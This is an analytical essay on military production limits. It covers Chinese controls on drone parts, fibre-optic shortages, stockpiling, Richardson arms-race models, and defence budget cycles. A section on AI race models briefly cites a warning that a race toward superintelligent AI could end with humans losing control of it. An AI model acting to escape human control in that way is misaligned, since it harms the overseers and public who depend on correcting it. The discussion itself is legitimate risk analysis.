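China can restrict the supply of drone parts by requiring export licences. A Chinese company that wants to sell a controlled part abroad has to tell the commerce ministry who will use it and for what. The ministry can refuse the licence or take a long time to answer. A buyer can try to get round this through a middleman in a third country, which adds cost and delay.

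Rules that took effect in September 2024 extended earlier controls to more of the equipment that drones carry, including certain infrared cameras, lasers and motion sensors. They also banned the export of any civilian drone if the seller knows it is for military use. In December 2024, Bloomberg reported that Chinese manufacturers had begun to limit sales of motors, batteries and flight controllers to the United States and Europe.

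China sanctioned Skydio, the largest American drone maker, in October 2024 after the company sold drones to Taiwan's fire service. Skydio had bought its batteries from a single supplier in China, so it had to ration them to one per drone for several months.

In April 2025 China began to require export licences for seven rare-earth metals and the magnets that contain them. The rules cover neodymium magnets with dysprosium or terbium, which help a magnet keep its strength in a hot motor, but not all neodymium magnets. In May, China's magnet exports were about three-quarters lower than a year earlier. They recovered over the summer as China granted more licences. In October 2025 China announced much wider rare-earth rules, and a few weeks later it suspended them for a year.

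The controls on Chinese parts don't seem to have stopped drone production anywhere. Ukraine's output kept growing, and the parts still arrived through intermediaries. It is hard to say how much faster output would have grown without the controls.

China's hold on parts affects Russia as well. In 2025 Russia bought almost 60 million kilometres of optical fibre, 10.5 per cent of world production, according to RBC-Ukraine (2026). Russia's only fibre plant, in Saransk, stopped production after Ukrainian drone strikes in 2025, so the country now depends completely on China. Chinese suppliers have since raised their prices for Russian customers by 2.5 to 4 times, according to Militarnyi's *Russia Faces Fiber Optic Price Surge from China*. The increases seem to result from a worldwide shortage rather than government policy. Russia copes with them better than Ukraine because it buys centrally and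 in bulk, while Ukraine's orders are spread over hundreds of companies and intermediaries.

Ukraine has responded by making more parts itself. In March 2025 the company Vyriy delivered 1,000 drones that it described as entirely Ukrainian, although locally made motors and circuit boards can still depend on imported magnets and chips. The United States began earlier, with a 2019 law that bars the Pentagon from buying drones with Chinese flight controllers, radios or cameras. In 2025 the Pentagon also bought a stake in MP Materials, an American rare-earth company that is building a magnet factory.

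Avoiding Chinese parts is expensive. The first Drone Dominance drones cost about $5,000 each, while a basic FPV drone in Ukraine costs around $500. American wages, small production runs and stricter requirements account for some of that difference.

The United States also has export controls on AI chips, but its limits on sales to China hardly affect drones because they cover powerful chips for data centres. A drone can recognise a tank using a module such as Nvidia's Jetson, whose performance is far below the limits. American rules on exports to Russia do cover such modules, but some still get through. In 2025, Ukrainian military intelligence found a Jetson module on a Chinese-made board inside a Russian V2U attack drone. Even if the supply were cut off completely, Russia could still build drones, but they would have less autonomy.

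### Do data centres and drones compete for the same parts?

Drone makers and data-centre builders compete for the same type of optical fibre, which can bend sharply without losing the signal. Data-centre builders want it because they pack a lot of fibre into tight spaces, and drone makers want it because they have to wind it onto small spools, as DroneXL explains.

All optical fibre starts as a preform, a thick glass rod that factories heat and draw into a thread. A new preform plant takes 18 to 24 months to build, according to the American Ceramic Society. Meta and other technology companies have signed contracts for several years of fibre. Producers reserve preforms for those contracts, which leaves less for drone workshops that buy a few weeks' supply at a time. BlueBird Tech, a Ukrainian manufacturer, reports that its fibre prices have risen tenfold, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI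 data center buildout triggers massive fiber optic cable shortage*.

Analysts disagree about how much of this is due to AI. The research firm TrendForce attributes the growth in demand to AI data centres and the networks that connect them, and expects world fibre supply in 2026 to fall 180 million kilometres short of demand, according to the Chinese business outlet 第一财经's *机构：预估2026年全球光纤供需缺口将达1.8亿芯公里* (2026). The American Ceramic Society thinks drones are the main reason prices surged. Ukraine's procurement agency blames both, according to benborges.xyz (2026).

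Drones are probably not the only cause of the shortage. The Chinese investment bank Huatai estimates that they could use 146 million kilometres of fibre in 2026, up 155 per cent from about 57 million. That increase of 89 million is only half of the shortfall reported by TrendForce. Huatai's estimate may also be too high. It works out to 22 kilometres for each of the 6.5 million FPV drones forecast in the Financial Times article for Russia and Ukraine, but some of those drones use radio and need no fibre.

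High prices have led Chinese fibre producers such as FiberHome to expand their preform capacity, according to DIGITIMES's *AI computing demand lifts fiber prices and volume* (2026). But a plant begun in mid-2026 wouldn't be ready until 2028.

There is little evidence that shortages of other parts limit drone output. Memory chips cost four or five times as much as they did about a year ago, and network operators are waiting 12 to 18 months for some optical equipment (杨, 2026, *AI 热潮推高光网络设备价格，交付最久得等一年半*). Higher memory prices should make AI-guided drones more expensive. If the memory in a guidance module used to cost $20, it would now cost $80 to $100. A hand-flown drone needs hardly any memory, so its price would barely change. But no drone maker appears to have blamed memory prices for a delay or a price increase.

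### Why stored drones go out of date

A country with limited output could stockpile drones before a war, but drones lose their military value much faster than missiles do, because each side keeps finding ways to stop the other's latest model. In Ukraine, jammers made many radio-controlled drones useless. Josiah's *ON ‘FIRMS’ Ground* reports that fibre-optic drones appeared in the summer of 2024. By 2025 Ukraine was "racing to catch up" with Russia's, according to The Kyiv Independent's *As Russia’s fiber optic drones flood the battlefield*. An army that had stockpiled radio-controlled drones in 2023 would have had to replace or rebuild many of them.

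If the enemy has a 10 per cent chance each month of finding a way to defeat a particular drone model, the chance that the model still works is 28 per cent after one year and 8 per cent after two. An army that stores 600,000 drones of that model would have, on average, about 170,000 useful ones if war came a year later. A factory that makes 50,000 up-to-date drones a month would produce that many in less than four months.

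The average hides a large risk, because an army that stored only one model would have either 600,000 working drones or none.

Production capacity is worth more than a stockpile only if the factory can change its design quickly. Onno Eichelsheim, the Dutch chief of defence, said that Ukrainian soldiers and manufacturers work directly with each other, sometimes daily, and that the Netherlands and its partners can't yet match their pace. If a Western army needs two years to approve a new radio, its factory will keep making the old one until then.

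Stockpiles still matter when a war could be decided in its first weeks. Taiwan, for example, might not be able to import anything during a Chinese blockade. One compromise is to store the parts that age slowly, such as frames, motors and explosives, and add the radios, cameras and software shortly before use. Batteries need replacing every few years regardless of what the enemy does.

A store of parts would also help the United States in a war with China, because any American factory that still depended on Chinese motors or batteries would lose its supply just when it needed to expand. Unused assembly lines would be of little help without those parts.

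## What do arms-race models predict when output or money is capped?

A country can end up with fewer weapons than it wants because its factories are at full capacity or it runs short of money. Mathematical models of arms races can help predict how its rival would respond and whether the type of limit matters.

The best-known model comes from Lewis Fry Richardson, a British physicist who began writing equations about the causes of war during the First World War. *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model* (Smith, 2020) explains that these equations have shaped most later thinking about how arms races develop, including much of the work by people who reject them.

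### Richardson's equations

Call the two countries X and Y, and let x and y be their levels of arms. Richardson wrote:

dx/dt = ky − ax + g

dy/dt = lx − by + h

In the first equation, dx/dt is the rate at which X's arms grow. The term ky is X's reaction to Y, because X adds weapons faster the more Y has. The term −ax is the effect of cost, which Richardson called "fatigue and expense". The more weapons X already has to pay for, the more slowly it adds to them. The constant g is "grievance", the rate at which X would arm if neither country had any weapons, and it is negative if X is content. The letters l, b and h are the corresponding constants for Y.

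Suppose X acquires one extra unit of arms. Y responds by adding l/b units before its own costs stop it. X then adds k/a units for each of those, or kl/(ab) in total. If kl/(ab) is below one, each round of reactions is smaller than the last and the race dies down. The race is therefore stable if ab > kl, meaning that the restraining effect of costs outweighs the reactions.

The formal derivation gives the same answer. Let u and v be the distances of x and y from the levels at which both countries would stop. Then du/dt = kv − au and dv/dt = lu − bv. Trying solutions that grow or shrink in proportion to e^(λt) gives

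λ² + (a + b)λ + (ab − kl) = 0

The two solutions for λ add up to −(a + b), which is negative, and their product is ab − kl. If ab > kl, both are negative and the distances shrink to zero. If ab < kl, one is positive and the distances grow exponentially. *Richardsonian Models of War Psychology*, a set of lecture notes, applies a simplified version of the model, as Richardson did, to European defence budgets from 1909 to 1913. In that case, reactions were stronger than the restraining effect of cost.

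### A cap on one side

Let a = b = 1, k = l = 0.5 and g = h = 10, with time in years. Each country stops when its level equals 10 plus half its rival's level, so both settle at 20. The race is stable because ab (1) is greater than kl (0.25).

Now suppose X can't go above 15. Y's equation becomes dy/dt = 7.5 − y + 10, so Y settles at 17.5. The cap lowers X by 5 units, and Y falls by 2.5 in response.

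The size of Y's response depends on l/b. If Y arms mostly for its own reasons, l is close to zero and a cap on X hardly affects Y. A cap on X cannot make Y arm more in this model, because Richardson assumed l is positive. Representing a rival that speeds up because it sees a chance to get ahead would require a negative l.

A tight budget and a production limit can lead to the same arms levels, but in this model only the budget loosens when a rival builds more. Suppose X has no production limit, but its voters become less willing to pay for weapons, which raises a from 1 to 1.25. X settles at 15 and Y at 17.5, as they did with the production limit. Then Y becomes more hostile, and h rises from 10 to 20. With the production limit, X stays at 15 while Y climbs to 27.5. With the tight budget, X responds to Y's buildup by spending more, and the countries settle at 20 and 30.

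That comparison treats *a* as a measure of cost. Smith points out that *a* and *b* could also stand for bureaucratic inertia, or for how quickly a country moves towards the level of arms it wants. The equations are the same in each case, so data that fit them don't show that cost is what slows a country down.

### Limits on the level and limits on growth

A production limit usually restricts how many weapons a country can add each year, not how many it can have. In the stable example, two countries that start with nothing each reach 18 units after about 4.6 years. If neither can add more than two units a year, reaching 18 takes about 9.4 years, but both still end up at 20.

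The difference matters more in an unstable race. In this example, k and l rise to 1.5, so kl is 2.25 while ab is still 1, and both countries start at 20.

| Limit | X after 10 years | Y after 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| None | about 5,900 | about 5,900 |
| X can add at most 10 a year | 120 | 175 |
| Both can add at most 10 a year | 120 | 120 |
| X can't go above 50 | 50 | 85 |

A ceiling on X's arms alone is enough to end the race. Once X stops building, Y has nothing new to react to, and its own costs bring its buildup to a halt. If X's yearly growth is limited instead, the race continues, but both sides grow by a constant amount each year rather than exponentially. Y adds 15 units a year while X adds 10, so Y pulls further ahead.

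If X's growth limit ends after three years, the race accelerates again. The two countries' combined arms are then about 1.6 years behind where they would have been without the limit, a delay only about half as long as the limit.

A limit on how fast a missile stockpile can grow eventually limits its size too, because missiles wear out. If Tomahawks last 20 years, as CSIS assumed in its estimates, a factory making 200 a year could maintain a stock of at most 4,000, and one making 1,000 a year could maintain at most 20,000. Reaching those ceilings would take 20 years, so the limit on growth matters more for the rest of this decade.

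The United States, China and Russia also watch one another, and Smith notes that a three-country race can be unstable even when each pair would be stable. Suppose each country's drag is 1 and it reacts to each rival with a strength of 0.6. Any two of them would be stable, but with three, each country's total reaction is 1.2, which exceeds its drag, and the race escalates without limit. Capping one country at 20 makes the race stable again. If grievances are 10, the other two settle at 55 each.

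### Caspary's spending ceiling

In Richardson's equations, arms grow without limit in an unstable race, although no country can spend more than it has. The political scientist William Caspary added a spending ceiling to the model in 1967. Rattinger (1976) reports in *Econometrics and Arms Races* that reviewers of the literature agreed Caspary's model was the most elaborate treatment of how economic burdens hold back an arms race.

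A simpler equation than Caspary's can illustrate the idea. It multiplies each country's reaction and grievance by (1 − x/C), where C is the ceiling and x is the country's own level. A country therefore responds almost fully to a threat when it is far below the ceiling and hardly responds when it is close. With the numbers from the unstable race, both countries settle at about 42 under a ceiling of 100 and at about 77 under a ceiling of 200. The ceiling slows the race long before either country reaches it, and raising it lets both arm further.

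Such a model is hard to check against real budgets. According to Rattinger, Caspary's equations can't be put in the linear form that standard statistical methods require, and most arms races are too short to provide much data. Statistical studies therefore used much cruder cost limits.

### Governments that choose how much to arm

Richardson said his equations described "what people would do if they did not stop to think". In *Some simple models of arms races*, Intriligator (1964) tried to account for the strategy and constraints that those equations neglected. Later economists gave each government a goal and a limited income, then worked out what it would choose.

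*Uncertainty and the Stability of the Armaments Race* (Brito and Intriligator, 1974) summarises an early example, Dagobert Brito's 1972 model. Each government divides its country's output between consumption and weapons, and pays for the upkeep of the weapons it already has. Brito assumed that each additional weapon adds less security than the one before, and proved that there is then a finite level at which both countries stop adding weapons. At that level, the security from one more weapon is worth exactly as much as the consumption given up for it.

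Limited resources therefore give the race a stopping point, but the countries may not reach it. Brito found that the stopping point is stable if governments respond only to the weapons that exist today, but that its stability is "in question" if they use current levels and trends to forecast what their rival will have. For example, a government that reads about a rival's plan to make 1,000 missiles a year from 2030 might start building now, even though the rival has few today.

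*Formulation of Richardson's Model of Arms Race from a Differential Game Viewpoint* (Simaan and Cruz, 1975) treats the race as a game in which each country keeps adjusting its purchases as weapons stocks change. A companion paper, *Nash Equilibrium Strategies for the Problem of Armament Race and Control*, shows that if costs are quadratic, the countries' best strategies have the same structure as Richardson's equations. Quadratic costs rise faster and faster as a country moves away from its target, but they never make another weapon impossible to buy, so they describe a tight budget better than a factory at full capacity. In this derivation, Richardson's coefficients depend on the governments' goals and costs, so a budget squeeze could change k as well as a, although the earlier example changed only a.

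*Perfect equilibrium in a model of competitive arms accumulation*, a 1987 working paper by Frederick van der Ploeg and Aart de Zeeuw, presents a similar model. A version appeared in a journal in 1990. In the working paper, two countries each choose between "guns" and "butter", and each country's security depends on the gap between its weapons and its rival's. If they cooperate, both stop buying weapons and let their stocks wear out, because equal cuts leave the gap unchanged. If they don't cooperate and each wants a lead, both keep buying.

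The model leads to Richardson's equations but fixes the drag at ψ + δ, where ψ is each country's reaction to its rival and δ is the rate at which weapons wear out each year. The drag is always larger than the reaction, so the race is always stable. For example, with ψ = 0.5 and δ = 0.05, the product of the two countries' drags (ab) is 0.3025, which is larger than the product of their reactions (kl), 0.25. Richardson had tried a version in which countries react to the gap between them, but it was always stable too, and he thought it inadequate because "arms races do occur".

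Van der Ploeg and de Zeeuw also found that countries hold fewer weapons when they can observe each other's stocks. If Y can see what X buys, X knows that each purchase will lead Y to buy more, which makes the purchase less attractive.

The same reasoning suggests that a production limit on X could speed up Y, though van der Ploeg and de Zeeuw don't study this case. If X's factories are already at capacity, Y can buy more weapons without expecting X to respond for several years, so it has less reason to hold back. This effect opposes the one in Richardson's model, where Y arms less because X has less. Which effect is larger depends on how much Y worried about X's response before the limit.

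All these models assume that each additional weapon costs at least as much as the one before. Intriligator and Brito argue in *Arms Races* (2000) that future models must allow for increasing returns to scale, where each unit gets cheaper as output grows. Smith explains that such a race can settle at any of several levels, some with many more weapons than others. The leading country also tends to extend its lead in the technology it has chosen, which gives weaker countries a reason to choose a different one.

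AI software is an extreme case of increasing returns, because it costs a lot to develop and almost nothing to copy. If increasing returns are strong, even a short interruption to one country's production could have lasting effects, since the country that kept producing would have lower costs afterwards.

### When does a missile shortage make AI more valuable?

Richardson's equations have only one kind of weapon, so they can't show a country moving from missiles to AI. The following calculation illustrates how that might work, but it is not a published result.

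Let a country's military force F depend on its munitions M and its military AI A, with constant returns, so that doubling both doubles the force. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily AI can replace munitions. Let the value of force be F^(1−θ)/(1−θ), where θ is positive and not equal to 1. When θ is high, extra force matters much more to a weak country than to a strong one.

The value of a little more AI is F^(−θ) × F_A, where F_A is the force that it adds. With constant returns, one more unit of munitions raises F_A by F_M × F_A/(σF), where F_M is the force that one more unit of munitions adds. The effect of more munitions on the value of AI is therefore

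F^(−θ−1) × F_M × F_A × (1/σ − θ)

Everything outside the bracket is positive, so having fewer munitions raises the value of AI only if the bracket is negative, which means σ > 1/θ.

A missile shortage makes AI less useful because the AI has fewer missiles to work with. But the shortage also weakens the country, so any extra force is worth more. Overall, the shortage makes AI more valuable if AI is a good enough substitute for missiles, and AI doesn't have to be as good a substitute if the country badly needs more force.

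The table shows what happens when a country with 100 units each of munitions and AI loses half its munitions. It gives the two equal weight.

| How easily AI replaces munitions (σ) | Value of extra AI if θ = 2 | Value of extra AI if θ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | up 61% | up 10% |
| 1 | up 41% | down 7% |
| 0.5 | no change | down 39% |
| 0.25 | down 63% | down 80% |

A missile shortage can therefore raise the value of one AI system and lower the value of another. Guidance software that lets a cheap drone replace a missile has a high σ, while software that only finds more targets has a low σ because hitting them still requires weapons. Software that helps a commander use fewer missiles has a σ closer to that of the drone guidance software, even though it runs at a headquarters.

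AI spending can also rise when the condition fails. Suppose a government plans to spend $60 billion on missiles and $40 billion on AI, but factories can fill only $40 billion of missile orders. If the government must still spend the full $100 billion on missiles and AI, the remaining $20 billion goes to AI even if AI has become less useful.

In the United States, though, that money may not exist. Congress appropriates money for particular purposes, so the Pentagon can't freely move it from missiles to software. The shortage has also led the Pentagon to seek more money for missiles, which would leave less for AI if the total is fixed.

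### Races in quantity and races in quality

The political scientist Samuel Huntington drew a related distinction in his 1958 essay *Arms Races: Prerequisites and Results* between quantitative races, in which countries build more of the weapons they already have, and qualitative races, in which they replace those weapons with new kinds.

Huntington thought quantitative races were more likely than qualitative ones to end in war, because they take a growing share of each country's resources until a government has to give up, negotiate or fight. A qualitative race doesn't need a larger budget every year, because the same engineers can move from one generation of weapons to the next.

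By this reasoning, limits on factories and budgets should slow a quantitative arms race much more than a qualitative one, and could push countries from competing on quantity to competing on quality. These limits should therefore restrict the number of AI-enabled weapons in service more than AI capability, which is mostly a matter of quality. For example, a country that can't build more missiles can still improve its software.

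Qualitative and quantitative races are harder to separate once the new weapon has to go into service. Better missiles are of little use until a factory has built enough of them, so a breakthrough can start a new quantitative race. A software update can be an exception, but only if the drones already in service have suitable cameras and computers. Otherwise, the army has to wait for a factory to build new hardware.

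### Why a temporary limit can make a rival hurry

The countries in Richardson's model react to the present, but a government may also care how long its rival's weakness will last. James Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) and Robert Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) explain how an expected change in power can lead to war even when both sides would prefer a deal.

Suppose X is short of missiles for a few years. Y has a 60 per cent chance of winning a war now but only 40 per cent once X's factories have caught up. The thing they disagree about is worth 100 to each, and a war would cost each side 5.

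If Y fights now, it can expect 60 − 5 = 55. If Y waits, X will expect 55 from a war and so will never concede more than 45. Y therefore does better by fighting now. X would promise Y 56 to avoid the war, but Y has no reason to believe X will keep that promise once X has recovered. Fearon calls this a commitment problem.

In this simple version, Y has a reason to attack if the expected change in power is larger than the total cost of the war. Here the change is 20 and the cost is 10. If Y's chance of winning would fall only to 55 per cent, a lasting deal would still be possible. X could also hand over something valuable straight away, which Y would keep whatever happened later, but X may not be able to hand over enough.

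A temporary cap on a country's weapons output or budget gives its rival a reason to act before the cap ends, whereas a permanent cap doesn't, because the rival would be in just as strong a position next year. A public plan to end the cap gives the rival a deadline. The United States may face this problem with its missile factories. The promise of much higher output by 2030 should deter a war in the 2030s, but it also gives China reason to think that its advantage in missiles might not last.

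Y could act early without going to war, either by making demands while X is weak or by rushing out weapons that it can build within a year. X has a reason to buy cheap drones to get through the dangerous period. Both would then field more weapons sooner, possibly by taking money and engineers from longer-term research.

Historians have used similar reasoning to explain why Germany went to war in 1939, but governments often let such opportunities pass. The United States had a large lead in nuclear weapons in the early 1950s and expected the Soviet Union to catch up, yet it didn't attack. One likely reason is the cost of war. If a war in the example cost each side 30 instead of 5, a change of 20 in the balance of power would be far too small to justify it. A war between nuclear powers could cost much more.

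Fearon also argued that wars can start because governments keep their real strength secret and have reasons to bluff. A government that is short of missiles has reason to deny it, as the Trump administration has done. If its rivals believe the denial, they won't see a temporary weakness to exploit. If they don't, they may also doubt later, truthful statements that the stocks have recovered.

### Models of races to build AI

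*Racing to the Precipice* (2013), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, presents one of the first formal models of an AI race. In the model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety, and more safety slows it down. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and the less safety the winner chose, the more likely its AI is to cause a disaster.

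For example, a team with a capability of 0.8 and a safety level of 0.5 scores 0.3. It loses to a team with a capability of 0.6 and a safety level of 0.2, which scores 0.4. The winner's AI then has an 80 per cent chance of causing a disaster.

In this model, each team chooses only how much time to spend on safety. Capability is fixed at the start, so no team can buy more of it or run out of money. A resource limit could still matter by changing the gap between the teams. Holding back the leader makes the race closer, which gives both teams a reason to be less careful, while holding back the second-place team lets the leader slow down.

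*Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023), by Mckay Jensen, Nicholas Emery-Xu and Robert Trager, models a race in which developers pay for computing power and divide their spending between performance and safety. When the developers are alike, more expensive computing makes the race safer only if performance grows faster with extra resources than safety does. Otherwise, it makes a disaster more likely. A limit on resources can therefore slow an AI race and also make it more dangerous.

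*AI Sovereignty* (Clancy and Naugle, 2026) includes more physical limits: AI chips, electricity, water and skilled staff. In its model, growing demand for AI creates a shortage of one of these inputs, and the country invests in more of it. New supply arrives after a delay that differs by input, so a country with plenty of chips can still stall because it lacks the electricity to run them. If the shortage lasts too long, demand for AI falls.

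Rivals can also attack each other's inputs, and Clancy and Naugle mention Iran's drone attacks on data centres. They expect countries' AI capabilities to grow quickly at first and then level off as resources become scarce, although those of a country that can draw on foreign chips or staff may keep growing for longer. The model is a diagram of causes and effects without numbers, so it can't show which shortage would come first. It also doesn't yet include other uses a country might have for the same electricity or workers.

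In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) warn, without using equations, that a race to build AI far more intelligent than people could lead to a war or to humans losing control of the AI. A country that expects its rival to build such AI first would have the same reason to act early as a country whose advantage in missiles is about to disappear. Because AI is hard to count, two governments could also disagree about which of them is ahead, and both could expect to win a war.

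Rendall and colleagues add that China doesn't yet seem determined to race for superintelligence. They also cite Fearon's argument that countermeasures could stop even a superintelligent AI from making a rival's nuclear weapons useless. If he is right, the shift in power would be smaller and there would be less reason to attack early.

None of these models of AI competition includes weapons production. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman assume that the race ends when the first team succeeds. Clancy and Naugle measure national power in AI by computing power, so a country with the largest data centres and no drones would rank above one with smaller data centres and a million drones. Rendall and colleagues mention the objection that brilliant ideas still have to go through procurement and production, but they discuss it as a limit on economic growth.

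Missile and drone factories would matter little if the first country to build a very powerful AI could use it to disable its rival's weapons or to build its own much faster. If the AI still needed ordinary missiles and drones, that country would be limited, like any other, by how fast its factories could make them.

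## Do defence budgets follow the rival or the domestic cycle?

In arms-race models, each country has a reaction function, a rule that sets its arms spending in response to its rival's. Researchers have looked for such reactions in budget data for about half a century and have found them surprisingly hard to detect.

### The United States and the Soviet Union

Researchers usually test whether a rival's spending helps to predict a country's budget, after allowing for last year's budget and other causes. In *Defense budget interactions revisited*, Shishko (1977) re-estimated a model of American, Soviet and Chinese budgets with new CIA figures. Neither of his two statistical methods gave estimates that could help in choosing a US strategy, even though the Cold War should have been the easiest case.

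A year later the political scientist Charles Ostrom did find a reaction to Soviet spending. He modelled the American budget process in four steps. The armed services ask for money with expected Soviet spending in mind, and then the president, Congress and the Pentagon each adjust the amount. His model closely reproduced US budgets from 1954 to 1973.

Most other tests found no US reaction to Soviet military spending, and *A Cybernetic Model of the U.S. Defense Expenditure Policy-Making Process* (Marra, 1984) described a growing consensus that there was none. The result was the same whether studies used total spending or the change from year to year. Marra found this hard to believe, because defence secretaries kept telling Congress that the budget had to grow to meet the Soviet threat. His own model covered fiscal 1947 to 1980 and assumed that officials look at only a few things, in order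 of importance. In it, US defence spending responded to Soviet behaviour as well as to domestic politics and the economy.

*U.S. Defense Spending and the Soviet Estimate* (Ostrom and Marra, 1986) then offered a way to reconcile the statistics with the speeches. It concluded that the US reaction to estimates of Soviet spending explained a very large part of the increase in the US defence budget after 1978.

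These estimates could be badly wrong. In 1976 the CIA roughly doubled its figure for the share of Soviet output that went to defence, and in 1983 it concluded that Soviet weapons purchases had hardly grown since 1976. The United States was therefore partly responding to a slower buildup than it believed. Such mistakes should be even easier to make with military AI, which is harder to count than tanks.

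### India, Pakistan and larger samples

India and Pakistan have fought several wars and are the standard example of an arms race outside the Cold War. *Determining Military Expenditures* (Dunne, Perlo-Freeman and Smith, 2008) describes them as one of the few pairs for which researchers have consistently found Richardson's pattern, but notes that an arms race does not appear in a study based on how hostile the two countries were.

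The Carnegie Endowment (2012) reported that spending studies did not agree on whether India and Pakistan had ever been in an arms race. Sharma and colleagues found that from 1960 to 2020, India's defence spending rose with its GDP, population and wars, while Pakistan's defence burden had no significant effect on it. Studies of other periods have found that both countries react to each other's spending, or that only Pakistan does. A reaction by Pakistan alone would make sense, because India has a much larger economy and also has to plan for a war with China.

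Dunne, Perlo-Freeman and Smith also studied military spending as a share of GDP in 136 countries between 1988 and 2003. In the version of their analysis that covers 103 countries, if the neighbours and regional powers that affect a country's security doubled their spending, its own military share would rise by about 9 per cent, for example from 2 to 2.17 per cent of GDP. If some of those neighbours were also hostile, a doubling of their spending would add less than half of 1 per cent, which is too small to distinguish from zero. War had a much larger effect, with a country's military share about 75 per cent higher in the most intense category of war than at peace.

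Countries varied widely around the average. Of the 35 countries with rivals in the data, eight clearly spent more when their rivals did, five clearly spent less, and 22 showed no clear response. Turkey was among the eight and Pakistan among the five. Each country had at most 16 years of data, so the individual results are shaky.

Two of the three authors had found a strong reaction to rivals in 2003, using spending figures from a US government agency. That reaction disappeared when they updated the work with figures from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). If it were real and steady, it should have appeared in both sets of data.

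### Why the estimates keep changing

Defence budgets usually grow slowly, so two countries' budgets can easily seem to react to each other when they don't. If one grows by 3 per cent a year and the other by 7 per cent, for unrelated reasons, the correlation between them over 20 years will be above 0.95. Researchers can avoid this by comparing yearly changes, but those are small and noisy, and the comparison may miss a real reaction that takes five years to reach the budget.

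Dunne and Smith (2007), in *The Econometrics of Military Arms Races*, argue that the strength of a country's reaction to its rival should in theory change over time, and that most of the evidence suggests it does. A new government may care less about the old enemy, or a third country may become the main threat. They conclude that a test of two countries has to take account of the wider strategic setting. They also warn that researchers have concentrated on races in which two similar countries build more of the same weapons, because those are the easiest to estimate. Dunne, Nikolaidou and Smith (2005), in *Is there an Arms Race between Greece and Turkey?*, wrote that attempts to estimate Richardson's arms race model had generally been unsuccessful.

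Competition in military AI may be especially hard to detect from total defence budgets. Most of a defence budget pays for salaries, fuel, repairs and buildings, and a government can respond to a rival's drones by moving money from tanks to drones without changing the total. Karaca (2026), in *The Military AI Competition Between the United States and China*, concludes that the two countries meet three of his four conditions for an arms race but lack the fourth, a sudden and continuing rise in both defence budgets. The lack of such a rise is good evidence against an arms race in overall spending but, like Scharre's figure, it is little help in judging how fast AI spending is growing.

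### What else moves a defence budget?

The best predictor of a defence budget is usually the previous year's budget, because soldiers are already on the payroll and half-built ships need more money to finish. Marra reports that the previous budget explains more of US military spending than any other factor in the studies he reviewed. He also asks whether this is a real explanation or a statistical effect of using total spending, which changes little from year to year.

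Marra found little support for the idea that presidents raise defence spending before elections to create jobs. Public opinion and party seem to matter somewhat more than elections. In Ostrom's model, strong public opposition to defence spending reduced both what the services requested and what Congress gave them, and Democratic presidents cut the services' requests more than Republican presidents did.

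Deficits have repeatedly led Congress to limit spending. The Congressional Research Service's *President's FY2027 Budget Request in Historical Context* (2026) lists a 1985 deficit-control law and laws from 1990, 2011 and 2023 that capped annual appropriations. None of these laws was a response to a foreign military, although the collapse of the Soviet Union made the 1990s caps easier to keep.

Interest groups push the other way, because weapons factories support jobs in legislators' districts. Marra cites a 1979 study that found three main drivers of US peacetime military spending: its use in steadying the economy, its value at elections, and pressure from institutions and constituencies. These pressures protect existing production lines best, since factories that haven't been built yet have no workers to object to cuts.

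### The American cycle since 1950

US defence spending has risen and fallen several times since 1950. The table uses inflation-adjusted figures from PolitiFact.

| Peak | Low point | Fall |
|---|---|---|
| Korean War: $484 billion (1952) | $227 billion (1955) | 53% |
| Vietnam War: $409 billion (1968) | $302 billion (1975) | 26% |
| Late Cold War: $507 billion (1987) | $364 billion (1996) | 28% |

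The size of each fall in defence spending depends on the years compared and the measure used. The Center for American Progress's *A Historical Perspective on Defense Budgets* puts the cut after the Korean armistice at only 27 per cent.

The next peak came in 2010, during the war in Afghanistan. In 2026 dollars, the Pentagon requested $717 billion in 1985, $1,007 billion in 2010 and $961 billion in 2026, according to CBO's *DoD's 2026 Budget Request and Plan for Funding* (2026). The budget fell from 2010 until about 2015, then rose again. For 2027, the U.S. government has requested 44 per cent more for defence as a whole than the 2026 level, which would set a record if Congress agreed.

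US defence spending never returned to its level before the Korean War. Policy Analysis (1988) quotes the former secretary of state Dean Acheson as saying "Korea saved us", and reports that spending in 1982 dollars stayed below $60 billion a year from 1947 to 1950 and never fell below $143 billion after 1952.

US defence spending has trended downwards as a share of GDP because the economy grew faster than the budget. Econofact puts it at 8 to 10 per cent in the 1950s and through the Vietnam era, about 4.5 per cent after Vietnam, 6 per cent under Reagan and about 3 per cent in 2025. AEI's *How Much Is Too Much* argues from this history that the country could spend 6 per cent of GDP on defence for a long time without economic harm, if it were willing to raise taxes or cut other spending. If that is right, the limit on the US defence budget is mostly political.

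The timing of changes in US defence spending fits American wars better than rivals' budgets. US spending fell by a quarter between 1968 and 1975, while American intelligence thought Soviet spending was rising steadily. It fell again between 2010 and 2015, while China's budget grew every year. The cuts after 1987 look more like a reaction to the rival, since the Soviet Union was withdrawing troops from Europe and then collapsed. But they began several years before the collapse and soon after the first deficit law.

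The rival still matters, because fear of the Soviet Union is a large part of why spending stayed so high after the Korean War. A threat that lasts for decades can raise overall spending without explaining why it goes up one year and down the next.

### Why munitions orders swing so much

When the Pentagon has to save money, munitions are among the easiest things to cut. CSIS points out that an aircraft or ship serves for about 30 years where allies and enemies can see it, while a missile stays in a bunker until it is needed for a war or expires. In peacetime, nobody will notice if the Pentagon buys 100 missiles instead of 200, as they would if it cancelled a ship, so the services have often used munitions money to pay for something else. After a war or a scare, they try to buy everything at once.

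The Air Force's missile account shows the pattern, based on figures from Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Pentagon Plans Major Boost in Spending and Research on Mass-Producing Munitions*.

| Fiscal year | Air Force missile funding |
|---|---|
| 2020 | $2.6 billion |
| 2021 | $2.2 billion |
| 2022 | $2.5 billion |
| 2023 | $3.3 billion |
| 2024 | $6.0 billion |
| 2025 | $5.1 billion |
| 2026 | $3.7 billion |
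| 2027 (request) | $11.4 billion |

The account nearly tripled between 2021 and 2024, then fell by 38 per cent over two years, and would triple again in 2027. It fell by 28 per cent between 2025 and 2026 alone, although CBO calculates that the Pentagon's total request for buying and developing weapons was 18 per cent above the 2025 level after inflation. Some of the swing comes from bookkeeping, because the 2025 figure includes reconciliation money that arrived only in the last months of the fiscal year. The change for factories was probably smoother than the table shows.

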